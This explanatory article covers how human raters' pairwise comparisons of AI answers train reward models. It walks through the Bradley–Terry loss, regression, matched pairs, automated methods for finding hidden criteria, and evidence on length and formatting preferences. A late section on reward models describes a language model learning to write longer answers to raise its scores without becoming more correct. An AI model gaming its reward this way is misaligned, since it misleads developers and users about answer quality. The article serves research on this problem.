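# What human raters rely on when they compare two AI answers, and what it means for reward-model training data

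## How a comparison between two answers becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. A language model first learns to continue text fluently by training on large amounts of it, but that training does not reward the model for giving users good answers. Developers therefore sample two or more answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choice. The reward model gives any answer a score, and further training shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to a broad range of everyday requests with the help of about 40 contractors. The result was InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

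Those contractors were raters, people who judge model answers. A developer usually wants raters to judge only some of an answer's attributes, which are describable properties such as its length, tone, correctness or use of headings. If raters also prefer long or confident answers, the reward model can learn that preference too.

Human comparisons are now one source of training signal among several. In mathematics and programming, developers can check an answer automatically against a known result or a set of tests. Elsewhere, a language model can compare answers instead of a person, or score an answer against a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. Developers still use human comparisons mainly where no automatic check exists. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA's account of an open dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of an engaging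 story, whose pace and creativity no rule can verify. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, although these companies had the strongest models. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that automatic checks and synthetic labels may make human preferences less important over time, but they still find human preferences central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Developers can also combine these methods. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), researchers collected human comparisons of long research reports to learn rubrics from them. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight any commercial model's training gives to human comparisons. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert calls the collection of such data the most opaque part of the process.

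### One comparison, from prompt to stored label

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper by researchers at Cambridge, Stanford and three other universities, prints two comparisons in full. The researchers tested whether people prefer answers that draw on stored facts about them. They had 87 participants judge answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, one model, picked at random from three, wrote two answers, one with access to nine stored facts about the user and one with access to none.

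One participant had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to set aside time for it. Answer A, written without the stored facts, laid out two work sessions, an evening rehearsal and a spare half hour the next morning, under headings for each part of the day. Answer B was shorter and put the main session between noon and two o'clock because the user is usually most productive then. The participant saw the answers side by side, with five options from "A much better" to "B much better", and chose "A much better". The database stored this as "a_much". The participant left the optional explanation box empty.

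The rater may, for example, have valued the rehearsal and the spare half hour, liked the headings, taken the greater length for thoroughness, or disliked an assistant that brings up personal habits. In the other printed comparison, a participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. One answer used the stored facts to work out that "them" meant a film trilogy and recommended one film a night, while the other had to ask. The participant slightly preferred the first answer but also gave no explanation, so this preference is no easier to interpret. Both participants chose the longer answer, which could easily be chance.

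A stored choice usually goes through some processing before training. The memory study began with 972 judgements, discarded 151 for failed attention checks and similar faults, and used only the 291 "much better" verdicts to fit and test its model. Wang and colleagues collect three to five judgements per pair on a scale from −3 to +3, keep the three that agree best, and drop the pair if even those differ by more than two points. They then average the three scores and round the result. Pairs that round to zero stay in the published dataset but aren't used to train the reward model. The processed record of which of two answers to the same prompt won is called the pairwise label. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the graded scale to "chosen" and "rejected", which removes the information about how strongly the winning answer was preferred.

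### From labels to scores

The usual bridge from choices to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and adding the same number to both changes nothing. Training then minimises a loss, which for a single label is

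loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred)

Suppose that, partway through training, the reward model gives answer A in the presentation example a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula puts the probability of a vote for A at 0.69. The rater did choose A, so the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the rater had chosen B, the loss would have been −log 0.31, or about 1.17. Each training step changes the model's parameters to widen the gap in favour of the chosen answer. The strength of this adjustment is proportional to the probability the model had given to the other outcome, which is 0.31 after a vote for A and 0.69 after a vote for B. A surprising label therefore moves the scores more than an expected one. If 100 raters judged this pair and 69 chose A, a difference of 0.8 would match the votes, because the difference between two scores is the logarithm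 of the odds.

Ouyang and colleagues used the same loss but collected comparisons more efficiently by having raters rank four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs, from which the researchers dropped ties. The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters whose final layer output a single number instead of the next word.

The loss contains two scores and a record of which should be higher. It doesn't use raters' reasons, even when they write them down. The reward model has to infer the criteria from whatever distinguishes winning answers from losing ones across thousands of pairs. If the winning answer in a dataset were always both more accurate and longer, a model that scored accuracy and a model that scored length would reach the same loss, and length is much easier to detect in a text. Real data are less extreme but present the same kind of problem.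 *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fitted a simple model with twelve features to its participants' choices, and the differences in number of headings and in length received the two largest weights, ahead of any feature related to memory.

A judge that is given the criteria still has to infer how much each one counts. An AI judge given the study's criteria as a rubric, without weights, predicted 59.6% of the participants' clear choices. The model that learned its weights from other participants' choices predicted 72.8%.

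### What raters are told

Developers use instructions to tell raters which attributes should count, and an attribute named in the instructions is a stated criterion. Lambert notes that outsiders normally don't see these instructions. The published ones vary enormously in how detailed they are.

Participants in the memory study receive two sentences of instructions. The first states that the answers differ in how they use memory, and the second reads: "Judge purely on which response you would prefer to receive as a user." Neither sentence describes an attribute as good or bad, although the first directs raters' attention to memory.

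Ouyang and colleagues published much longer instructions, from the final evaluations of their models. Raters were to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and the instructions include examples of each. Helpfulness includes using clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask, and "not giving overly long or rambling answers". In borderline cases, raters were to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The final instruction was to use their best judgement.

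The HelpSteer3 guidelines also rank the criteria. A rater scores each answer from 1 to 5 on several scales, then states a preference based mainly on overall helpfulness, then on correctness and completeness, then on clarity. In an example of how to weigh mistakes, the user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other wrongly names England but gets the date and city right. The rater should prefer the first, despite its extra mistake, because it correctly answers what the user asked. Formatting counts towards clarity, so raters should generally favour answers that are "more readable due to their formatting". Length and complexity should normally have no direct influence, but when two answers seem tied, the rater should "slightly prefer the shorter one".

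Even this text lets each rater decide some of what counts, because its leading criterion, overall helpfulness, includes "any other relevant quality consideration not captured yet".

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* has stricter guidelines for how raters compare research reports. The 16 raters consider four dimensions, may not declare a tie, and write one to three sentences on the main reason for their choice. The researchers suggest spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and flag any pair that a rater finishes in under three minutes.

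### Criteria that go unstated, unreported or unnoticed

A hidden criterion is an attribute that influences raters' choices although the instructions do not name it. Headings may have been one in the memory study. "Hidden" means only that the instructions omit the criterion, so a participant may have known that the headings helped and might have said so if asked.

A rater who has to explain a decision in a sentence or two will mention the reasons that seem most important, or most respectable, and leave out the rest. Wang and colleagues searched the short justifications in their dataset for words linked to particular reasons. About 49% contained a word related to correctness, and 31% contained a word related to length or detail, such as "concise" or "thorough". In the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, whose justifications were more than twice as long, the figures were 68% and 47%. Wang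 and colleagues attribute the difference to the space raters had. The two datasets also differ in their prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a brief comment that doesn't mention length is weak evidence that length didn't affect the rater's choice.

Raters do not notice everything that influences them, and a comment box will not capture the influences they miss. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who scored requests for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the requests asked, in different technical phrasing, how to raise a nuclear reactor's power while overriding its safety systems. One got 100 and the other 0. The rater is very unlikely to have meant the phrasing to decide the score, though inattention could also explain the gap. Some researchers look for traces of such influences in behaviour. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) supplements raters' choices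 with a record of how they read. In one of its examples, a user wants interesting flavourings for beef patties, and the winning answer includes an odd remark about mayonnaise as a weapon. Estimates of the rater's gaze cluster on that remark. Gaze shows where the rater's attention went, but not whether the remark helped the answer or nearly made it lose.

### When a label is faithful

A rater who relies on a hidden criterion is not necessarily making a mistake. A schedule with headings may well serve someone planning a busy day better than the same advice in one block, and a rater who chooses it for that reason has judged well. The HelpSteer3 guidelines list readable formatting as a criterion and the memory study's instructions do not mention it, so the same preference for headings would be stated in one project and hidden in the other. Relying on an attribute becomes a problem when raters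 take it as a sign of something else, such as when neat headings make a wrong answer look reliable.

It therefore matters whether the label is faithful, meaning that it tracks what the collector intends to measure or what the rater would endorse on careful reading. These two standards often agree, but they can conflict. A developer who wants labels for factual accuracy may get a vote for the warmer of two answers, and the rater may stand by it after a second and third reading. The word "helpful" makes such conflicts more likely. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Each could label consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal that they are measuring different things.

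The priorities a collector gives raters can also change within a project. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". A rater who followed both sets of instructions could therefore choose the more helpful but less truthful of two answers when labeling training data and reject the same answer in the final evaluations.

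Careful reading does not always lead to a settled view. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a rater had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them. That proportion applies only to cases selected for their inconsistency, and the raters were scoring single answers rather than pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably rest on stable preferences. The memory study offers some support for this. Ten of its participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same answer in 74% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called it "much better", and in 59%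 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better".

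## How researchers infer what raters relied on

Researchers cannot tell why a rater preferred an answer from the choice alone, even if the rater would make the same choice again. To look for the reason, they can relate choices to attributes they have measured, build pairs of answers that differ in a single attribute, use software to search a dataset for attributes worth testing, or ask the raters. These methods can mislead in different circumstances, so the claim that raters used a hidden criterion is more credible when several methods support it.

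### Regression on chosen attributes

Researchers list attributes that might matter, measure each one in both answers, and work out which ones correlate with winning. In an early example, *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied summary comparisons that OpenAI had collected. Their main sample was 5,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They sorted the summaries into quartiles by length, by how much of the post they covered, and by their share of new and complex words. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each summary was fluent, clear, and faithful to the post's style and purpose, and to split it into single facts and check whether any were invented or irrelevant. The raters' instructions did not mention style or complex words, so these attributes would be hidden criteria if they influenced the raters' choices.

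Hu and colleagues then turned the comparisons between summaries into comparisons between attributes. When one summary beat another, they dropped the attributes that both shared and gave each remaining attribute of the winner a win over each remaining attribute of the loser. They used a version of the Bradley–Terry model to calculate each attribute's strength from these wins. The strongest attribute was serving the same purpose as the post (0.074), followed by clarity (0.059) and matching the post's style (0.050). The weakest was containing many invented facts (0.007). The ratio between two strengths gives the odds that one attribute beats the other, so the strongest would beat the weakest about 92% of the time.

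This scoring can credit attributes that had no effect on the rater's choice. If a summary wins because it is accurate, its length and vocabulary get credit too. Hu and colleagues call the assumption "quite strong", and some attributes occurred together in their data. Short summaries tended to cover little of the post, and fluent, clear summaries tended to be free of invented facts. A high strength therefore shows that winning summaries often have the attribute, but not that raters cared about it.

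### A worked example of confounding

A confound is an attribute that varies together with the one under study. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and the correct answer is the longer one in 60 of them. Raters care only about correctness, and they pick the correct answer 90% of the time.

| | Pairs | Longer answer wins | Correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
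| Longer answer is correct | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Shorter answer is correct | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| All pairs | 100 | 58 | 90 |

The longer answer wins 58% of the comparisons, although length didn't influence any of the raters' choices. A researcher who measured only length would report that raters like long answers. The effect disappears when the researcher holds correctness fixed, because the correct answer wins 90% of the time whether it is longer (54 of 60) or shorter (36 of 40).

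Logistic regression makes this kind of comparison for many attributes at once. Its formula is

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β·Δz + γ·Δx), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Δz is the difference between answers A and B in the attribute of interest, and Δx is their differences in the other measured attributes, the controls. The constant α accounts for any tendency to favour whichever answer appears as A. The formula is the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, with a weighted sum of attributes in place of the reward model's scores. Fitting the regression means finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

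In the example, the length difference is +1 if A is the longer answer and −1 if B is, and the correctness difference is +1 if A is the correct answer and −1 if B is. A regression on length alone gives a coefficient of 0.32. When correctness is added, its coefficient is 2.20 and the coefficient of length falls to zero.

Coefficients on this scale are hard to interpret, so researchers often convert them into a win-rate effect. This is how many percentage points an answer's chance of being preferred changes when an attribute changes and the measured controls stay fixed. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) calculate it as A's predicted chance of winning when A shows more of the attribute, minus A's chance when B shows more. Without controls, the win-rate effect of length in the example is 58 minus 42, or 16 points.

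On LMArena, a public website where users compare chatbots, this method gives Markdown formatting an effect of +19 points. This means that when two answers are equally long, the more formatted one wins about 60% of the time and the less formatted one about 40%. The effect is the difference between those two win rates, not an increase from 50% to 69%.

### What controls can and cannot do

A regression can hold fixed only what the researcher has measured, and a poor measurement removes only part of a confound. Suppose the researcher in the example doesn't know which answers are correct and relies on a judge who is right in 80% of the pairs and errs at random. The answer the judge calls correct then wins 79% of the time when it is longer and 68% when it is shorter. Length now seems to add 10 points to an answer's win rate. This happens because some of the answers the judge calls correct are wrong,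 and since correct answers tend to be longer, the shorter ones are more likely to be wrong.

Controls can also remove too much. If raters like worked examples, and worked examples make answers longer, then holding length fixed compares an answer that has examples with an equally long answer that has something else instead. That comparison is reasonable, but a developer may want to know whether adding examples to an answer, and so lengthening it, makes it more likely to win. Movva and colleagues control for length in all their analyses but describe the control as optional. Without it, attributes that resemble length turn up among the apparent preferences.

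Ordinary regression also assumes that every vote is an independent piece of evidence. Seven votes on the same pair are not independent if one answer is plainly better, and neither are 20 votes by a rater who always leans the same way. Mixed-effects models allow for both. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used one to analyse how often raters preferred stories by reasoning models:

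logit P(y_ia = 1) = β₀ + u_i + v_a

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and y_ia is 1 if rater a prefers the reasoning model's story in pair i. β₀ is the general tendency, u_i is the shift for that pair, and v_a is the shift for that rater. The statistical model assumes that both kinds of shift follow normal distributions and estimates the spread of each.

Votes clustered by pair contain less information than the same number of independent votes. In the story study, seven raters judged 20 pairs in each match-up between models. After allowing for the clustering, the researchers calculated that the smallest effect these 140 votes could reliably detect was about 13 percentage points. Pooling three match-ups, for 420 votes, lowered that minimum to about 7 points. Many plausible hidden criteria would have smaller effects.

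The story formula contains no attributes, so it can only show which kind of story wins. To study raters' criteria, researchers add differences in the answers' attributes to the formula. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) does this for answers to research questions, with a separate intercept, or starting level, for each of eight fields. The researchers could not fit a more complex structure to the human votes because they had 169 observations and answers from only two models.

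A mixed-effects model can also let an attribute matter more to some raters than to others. Movva and colleagues give each rater a separate coefficient:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β_a·z + γ·Δlength), with β_a drawn from a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ

Here z is how much more A shows the attribute than B does, β is the average preference, and τ measures how much raters differ. For prose instead of bulleted lists, the estimates are −0.37 for β and 0.42 for τ. The average rater prefers lists, but raters vary enough that about 18% prefer prose. A regression with a single coefficient would not show this minority.

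### Matched pairs

In a matched pair, the two answers differ in one attribute and are as alike as possible in the rest. The researcher takes an answer, edits it or has a language model rewrite it, shows raters both versions in random order, and counts the votes. To test length in the worked example, the researcher would write a long and a short version of the same correct answer. Raters who cared only about correctness would split their votes evenly. The researcher wouldn't have to measure correctness or any other attribute the two versions share, including ones they hadn't thought of.

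This makes matched pairs better evidence of cause than a regression on existing answers. If raters clearly favor one version, the edit caused that preference. But the edit may have changed more than the researcher intended. Removing the headings from the presentation schedule in the previous section would make it shorter and harder to scan, and it might then need extra sentences to mark where the evening begins. Deleting "probably" makes a sentence more confident, but it also shortens the sentence and can make a true claim false.

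When language models rewrite a text, they also make changes they weren't asked to make. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts by people with versions that a language model had tried to improve. They tended to find the rewritten versions clearer, which the prompts had often asked for, and slightly more authentic, which the prompts had not directly asked for. The model may have changed more than clarity, or raters who found a text clearer may have credited it with other virtues too. Either way, a researcher who saw only that raters preferred the rewritten texts could not attribute that preference to clarity alone.

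The memory study had the same problem because its paired answers differed in headings and length as well as in their use of stored facts.

Researchers can measure the other attributes in both versions, then discard pairs where these differ too much or control for them in a regression. They can also make the same change in several ways. If raters respond similarly to a human edit and to rewrites by two different models, their response is less likely to be caused by a side effect of one rewriting method.

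Matched pairs can show that an attribute is able to sway raters' choices, but even perfect pairs can't show how many labels in an existing dataset it swayed, which is usually what developers want to know. This is because the one difference between two nearly identical answers stands out, whereas in an ordinary comparison raters weigh it against dozens of others.

### Letting a language model propose the criteria

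Regressions and matched pairs test attributes that researchers already suspect influence raters. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to look for criteria without listing candidates in advance. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a set of written principles, called a "constitution". The inverse method starts from raters' judgements and searches for principles that would reproduce them.

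The method has five steps. A language model reads one pair at a time, along with the rater's choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Because many proposals are near-duplicates, the software groups similar ones, then keeps one from each group at random. A language model next applies every remaining principle to every pair and records whether the principle favours the first answer, favours the second or is irrelevant. Finally, the software discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or that do not help to reproduce the raters' choices. It ranks the rest by how many times they favour the answer the rater chose minus how many times they favour the other one.

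Findeis and colleagues first tried this on small artificial datasets whose rules they had chosen, such as preferring cats to dogs or lemon ice cream to raspberry. The method often recovered principles close to these rules. They also took real comparisons from the AlpacaEval dataset and reversed every label. GPT-4o reproduced 66% of the reversed labels on 65 new pairs when given principles derived from 65 other reversed pairs, compared with 27% without the principles.

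With the raters' original labels, the principles brought no improvement, because GPT-4o already agreed with most of the choices. So when a language model given a list of principles reproduces raters' choices on ordinary data, it may be relying on its own similar preferences rather than on the principles.

Findeis and colleagues state that the principles are correlations. Several lists of principles may explain the same labels equally well, and nothing shows that raters followed any of them. Some lists for the original AlpacaEval labels included a preference for verbose or redundant answers. The researchers doubt that raters applied this preference consciously.

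### Measuring traits with an AI judge

A later toolkit from some of the same researchers can also generate criteria in this way, but its published experiments mostly use a fixed list of 40 traits. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, have an AI judge decide which answer in each pair shows more of a trait, with "both" and "neither" as further options. They compare these decisions with the human labels and calculate

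strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picks one answer. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far two sets of decisions agree beyond chance. It equals (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, here 0.5. In the worked example, "is longer" agrees with the raters' choices in 58 of 100 pairs, so κ is 0.16. Since one answer is always longer, relevance is 1 and strength is also 0.16. This is the 16-point win-rate effect without controls, on a different scale. Because there are no controls, strength includes the influence of everything that tends to accompany a trait.

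The method also depends on whether the AI judge recognises the traits. To check this, two researchers labelled 101 comparisons for ten traits without seeing the judge's decisions. The table below shows their agreement with the judge on four of the traits, counting only comparisons where both the researchers and the judge thought the trait applied.

| Trait | AI judge and combined human label | The two people with each other |
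|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 95% | 89% |
| More structured formatting | 89% | 92% |
| More confident statements | 84% | 67% |
| More factually correct | 64% | 90% |

The combined human label leaves out pairs in which the two people chose opposite answers, which somewhat inflates the AI judge's agreement rate. The sample is also small, and it is not ideal for people to evaluate a toolkit they designed. Still, the contrast between verbosity and correctness is large. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the judge added little information about correctness, although the two people usually agreed about it.

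Inaccurate correctness labels are a problem for studies of style, because correctness is the control they need most. If a judge that was right 64% of the time supplied the labels in the worked example, controlling for correctness would reduce the apparent effect of length only from 16 points to about 15.

The judge's errors may not be random either. Findeis and colleagues found that when the judge rated an answer as more correct, it also tended to rate it as longer, better structured, more confident and having more examples. Better answers may in fact have these traits, but the judge may also rate answers as more correct because they have them, as a hurried rater might. If so, a regression that controlled for the judge's verdicts would remove some of the preference for style that the researcher wanted to find.

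### Learning the attributes from the answers

*What's in My Human Feedback?*, or WIMHF, finds candidate attributes by analysing how the answers differ, before it uses any labels. Movva and colleagues first compute an embedding of each answer, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then subtract B's embedding from A's. The result represents how the two answers differ, but no single number in it has a clear meaning.

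They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, which is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a limited set of features. The network learns 32 features for each dataset but can use an average of only about four per pair. This restriction makes each feature more likely to match a recognisable kind of difference, such as one answer using emojis and the other not. A positive value means A shows more of the feature, and a negative value means B does.

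To name each feature, a language model then reads five pairs in which the feature has a high value and describes what separates the answers. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if this model's judgements correlate significantly with the feature's actual values. They generate five descriptions per feature and use the one that does best. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in a dataset pass this test.

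The surviving features show a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the attributes that differ between its paired answers. The labels can carry information only about these attributes. If both answers in every pair were equally serious, for example, no number of votes could show whether raters like jokes. Movva and colleagues then regress the label on each feature, controlling for the difference in word count, to find the expressed preferences, which are the attributes that predict which answer the raters chose.

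The researchers test how well the features explain raters' choices by comparing the features' predictions with those of a reward model trained on the same kind of labels. They measure this with the AUC, the probability that a model gives answer A a better chance of winning in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in a randomly chosen pair that B won. Guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, the features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On LMArena, the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, they achieved only 30%, so most of what helped the reward model predict those choices remains unidentified.

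Movva and colleagues also compared their method, WIMHF, with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten features from each method on five datasets. With length and the method's other features held fixed, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The older method tended to find broad principles, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and missed some specific ones, including the preference for Markdown on LMArena. When the researchers put both sets into one regression, 34 of WIMHF's features and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's remained significant, so both methods found preferences that the other missed.

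The researchers first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming problems. Correctness may decide most labels on such questions, and embeddings probably do not represent it. The exclusion is sensible, but it means that WIMHF cannot show how much formatting or tone matters compared with correctness. The researchers also kept borderline questions, and many open questions have partly factual answers. If a feature appears in the more accurate answers to these questions, raters would seem to prefer the feature itself, as they did with length in the worked example.

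### Asking the raters

Researchers can ask raters why they chose an answer, but psychologists have long doubted such explanations. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their judgements and instead give reasons that seem plausible to them. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly. Similarly, a rater influenced by an answer's headings could sincerely write that they chose it because it was more helpful.

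In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, some participants expressed generally negative attitudes towards writing by language models, although raters in the study tended to prefer the texts that a model had rewritten. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people's attitudes towards such writing can differ from their experience of reading it.

Movva and colleagues found more agreement between raters' explanations and the inferred features than this history might suggest. Some raters in Community Alignment, one of their datasets, had written down why they preferred an answer. The researchers' method, WIMHF, never used these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, the researchers asked a language model whether the explanation mentioned any of the four features active in that pair, and it found a match in 60.4% of cases. With four random inactive features instead, it found a match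 in 33.3%. In one match, a rater chose a plan for a bicycle tour because the list format made the route easier to follow, and the most active feature was the use of a list instead of prose.

The 27-point gap is good evidence that the features correspond to things people notice, but weaker evidence that people know what influenced their choices. A feature is active because the two answers differ in that respect, whether or not the difference affected the choice. A rater who chose for some other reason and then looked for a respectable one would probably still name a real difference between the answers, which would count as a match. The language model also ignored direction when matching, so an explanation that praised an attribute could match a feature representing the absence of that attribute.

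A mismatch between a rater's explanation and the most active feature doesn't prove that the rater was mistaken. One rater said they preferred the most structured of several plot outlines, while the most active feature concerned time management. The explanation may have been accurate and the feature irrelevant to the choice.

The reasons raters give are most useful as hypotheses that researchers can test against their votes. If a rater often praises brevity, a regression on that person's other votes can show whether they tend to choose shorter answers. Matched pairs can then show whether shortening an answer changes the vote.

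### Why a reward model can learn what raters never used

Researchers who study raters try to separate the features that cause a rater's choice from those that only correlate with it. Reward-model training doesn't make this distinction, because it rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label. In the worked example, a reward model that always gave both answers the same score would have an average loss of 0.693. A model that scored only length could reach 0.680, and one that recognised correct answers perfectly could reach 0.325. Length would add nothing to perfect recognition, so training would give it no weight.

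But a reward model has to infer correctness from the text, and it makes mistakes. Suppose it can tell which answer is correct in 80% of pairs, like the fallible judge above. Using that ability alone, it could reach a loss of 0.573. If it also gave some credit for length, it could reach 0.566. The gain is small but consistent across the dataset, so training gives the reward model a preference for length that no rater had.

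A preference for longer answers is justified as a prediction about this dataset, because longer answers in it are correct more often. The preference stops being justified when the language model learns to write longer answers to get higher scores, since extra length does not make an answer correct.

Community Alignment contains a likely case of such a correlate. According to Movva and colleagues, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win-rate effect of −34 points, although three quarters of the dataset's raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Judging by the rejected answers, raters probably disliked advice they had not asked for. For example, when one user wanted ideas for stylish clothes for a formal event, an answer advised renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. A reward model could instead learn to penalise sustainability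 as a topic, even when users ask about it.

An association that disappears under the right controls may be no evidence of what raters wanted, but it still matters to a developer because a reward model that can't reliably detect the real criterion may learn the association anyway.

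## Length and layout

Software can count an answer's words, headings and bold passages, so length and layout are among the easiest attributes to study. In several large datasets, people choose the longer or more heavily formatted answer more often than chance. The size of this preference varies widely, and researchers disagree about whether a preference for length is a fault in the labels or a sign that longer answers tell users more.

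### A rule that always picks the longer answer

One way to gauge the influence of length is to measure how often a rule that always picks the longer answer would match the human choice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what can go wrong when developers correct a single bias in a reward model, cites rates of 57.1% for Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and 57.7% for PRISM. Guessing would match 50% of choices.

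These two figures come from the work on Inverse Constitutional AI. Findeis and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs of answers. They picked out by hand the principles that looked like biases, then had the same model apply each one to about 13,000 pairs with human labels. Both figures are for the principle of selecting the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". The model judged which answer fit that description, without using a word count, and people chose which answer they preferred.

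The table shows how often this principle and two related ones agreed with the human labels. The figures in brackets are the share of pairs for which GPT-4o-mini marked each principle as applicable.

| Select the answer that… | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.1% (97%) | 57.7% (97%) | 52.2% (80%) |
| provides a numbered list | 62.3% (46%) | 71.6% (18%) | 73.4% (12%) |
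| contains redundant information | 39.7% (13%) | 35.1% (3%) | 44.7% (7%) |

The length rule is a weak predictor of any single choice, but it applies to almost every pair. In Chatbot Arena, it predicts about 7 more choices per 100 pairs correctly than guessing. The numbered-list rule is more accurate where it applies, but it applies to fewer than half of the pairs, so it gains only about 6. The PRISM result is more surprising because the models in that dataset had been told to keep their answers short.

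Longer answers could win 57% of comparisons even if raters didn't want length. In the worked example in the previous section, the longer answer won 58% of the comparisons although the raters cared only about correctness.

### How much the length effect varies

The same rule barely beats guessing on AlpacaEval. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a similar result in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where the chosen answers are only slightly longer than the rejected ones and length alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

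MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs, shows a much stronger effect. The strengths that Findeis and colleagues report in *Feedback Forensics* imply that the more verbose answer won at least 65% of the experts' choices and at least 68% of the non-experts'. The 2026 study of citations found no significant length effect in one dataset but an increase of 21.4 points per standard deviation of length in another.

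Some of this variation probably comes from how much the paired answers differ in length. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of human and AI judges on multilingual answers, groups pairs by the difference in word count. People slightly favoured the longer answer, and this preference grew as the gap widened but weakened once the gap exceeded 100 words. The researchers had capped answers at 300 words and suspect that some of the longest contained gibberish, because models often write poorly in languages other than English. If the paired answers in a dataset were nearly equal in length, raters would have little opportunity to show a length preference.

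The relationship also seems to be nonlinear when people rate answers one at a time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem, and longer answers contained more repetition. A regression with one coefficient for length averages over the rise and the later fall. Two datasets could therefore give different coefficients even if their raters had identical tastes, because one contained more answers long enough to be repetitive.

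### Headings, lists, bold type and emoji

Layout has a more consistent effect than length. Movva and colleagues found that only two attributes predicted human choices across all their datasets: direct, relevant answers and structured formatting instead of prose. On LMArena, Markdown formatting has an effect of +19 points at equal length, and the two answers differ in Markdown formatting in 45% of pairs. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers an answer's win rate by 48 points, so an answer with bullets wins roughly three times out of four against one without them. A minority of raters prefer prose, however.

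It is hard to tell from these estimates which element of the layout matters. The LMArena feature combines headings, lists and bold type, which tend to appear together. The table above separates out numbered lists but doesn't hold length or anything else fixed. For bold and italic text, Findeis and colleagues report strengths of 0.15 to 0.17 among MultiPref's human raters, compared with 0.22 to 0.26 for structured formatting in general. Those figures have no controls either, so the ones for bold and italic text may reflect the effect of the headings and lists around it.

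There is even less evidence on emoji. Movva and colleagues tested an attribute that combined emoji with jokes and exclamations. LMArena's users strongly preferred answers with it, but in PRISM it had the largest effect of any attribute tested, and that effect was negative. These results don't show how much the emoji contributed.

Length and layout are also hard to separate. Headings and lists add words, and a writer with more to say has more reason to use them. The apparent effect of other traits can also come partly from length. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models with human and simulated users, the estimates for several traits shrink when the statistical models include length.

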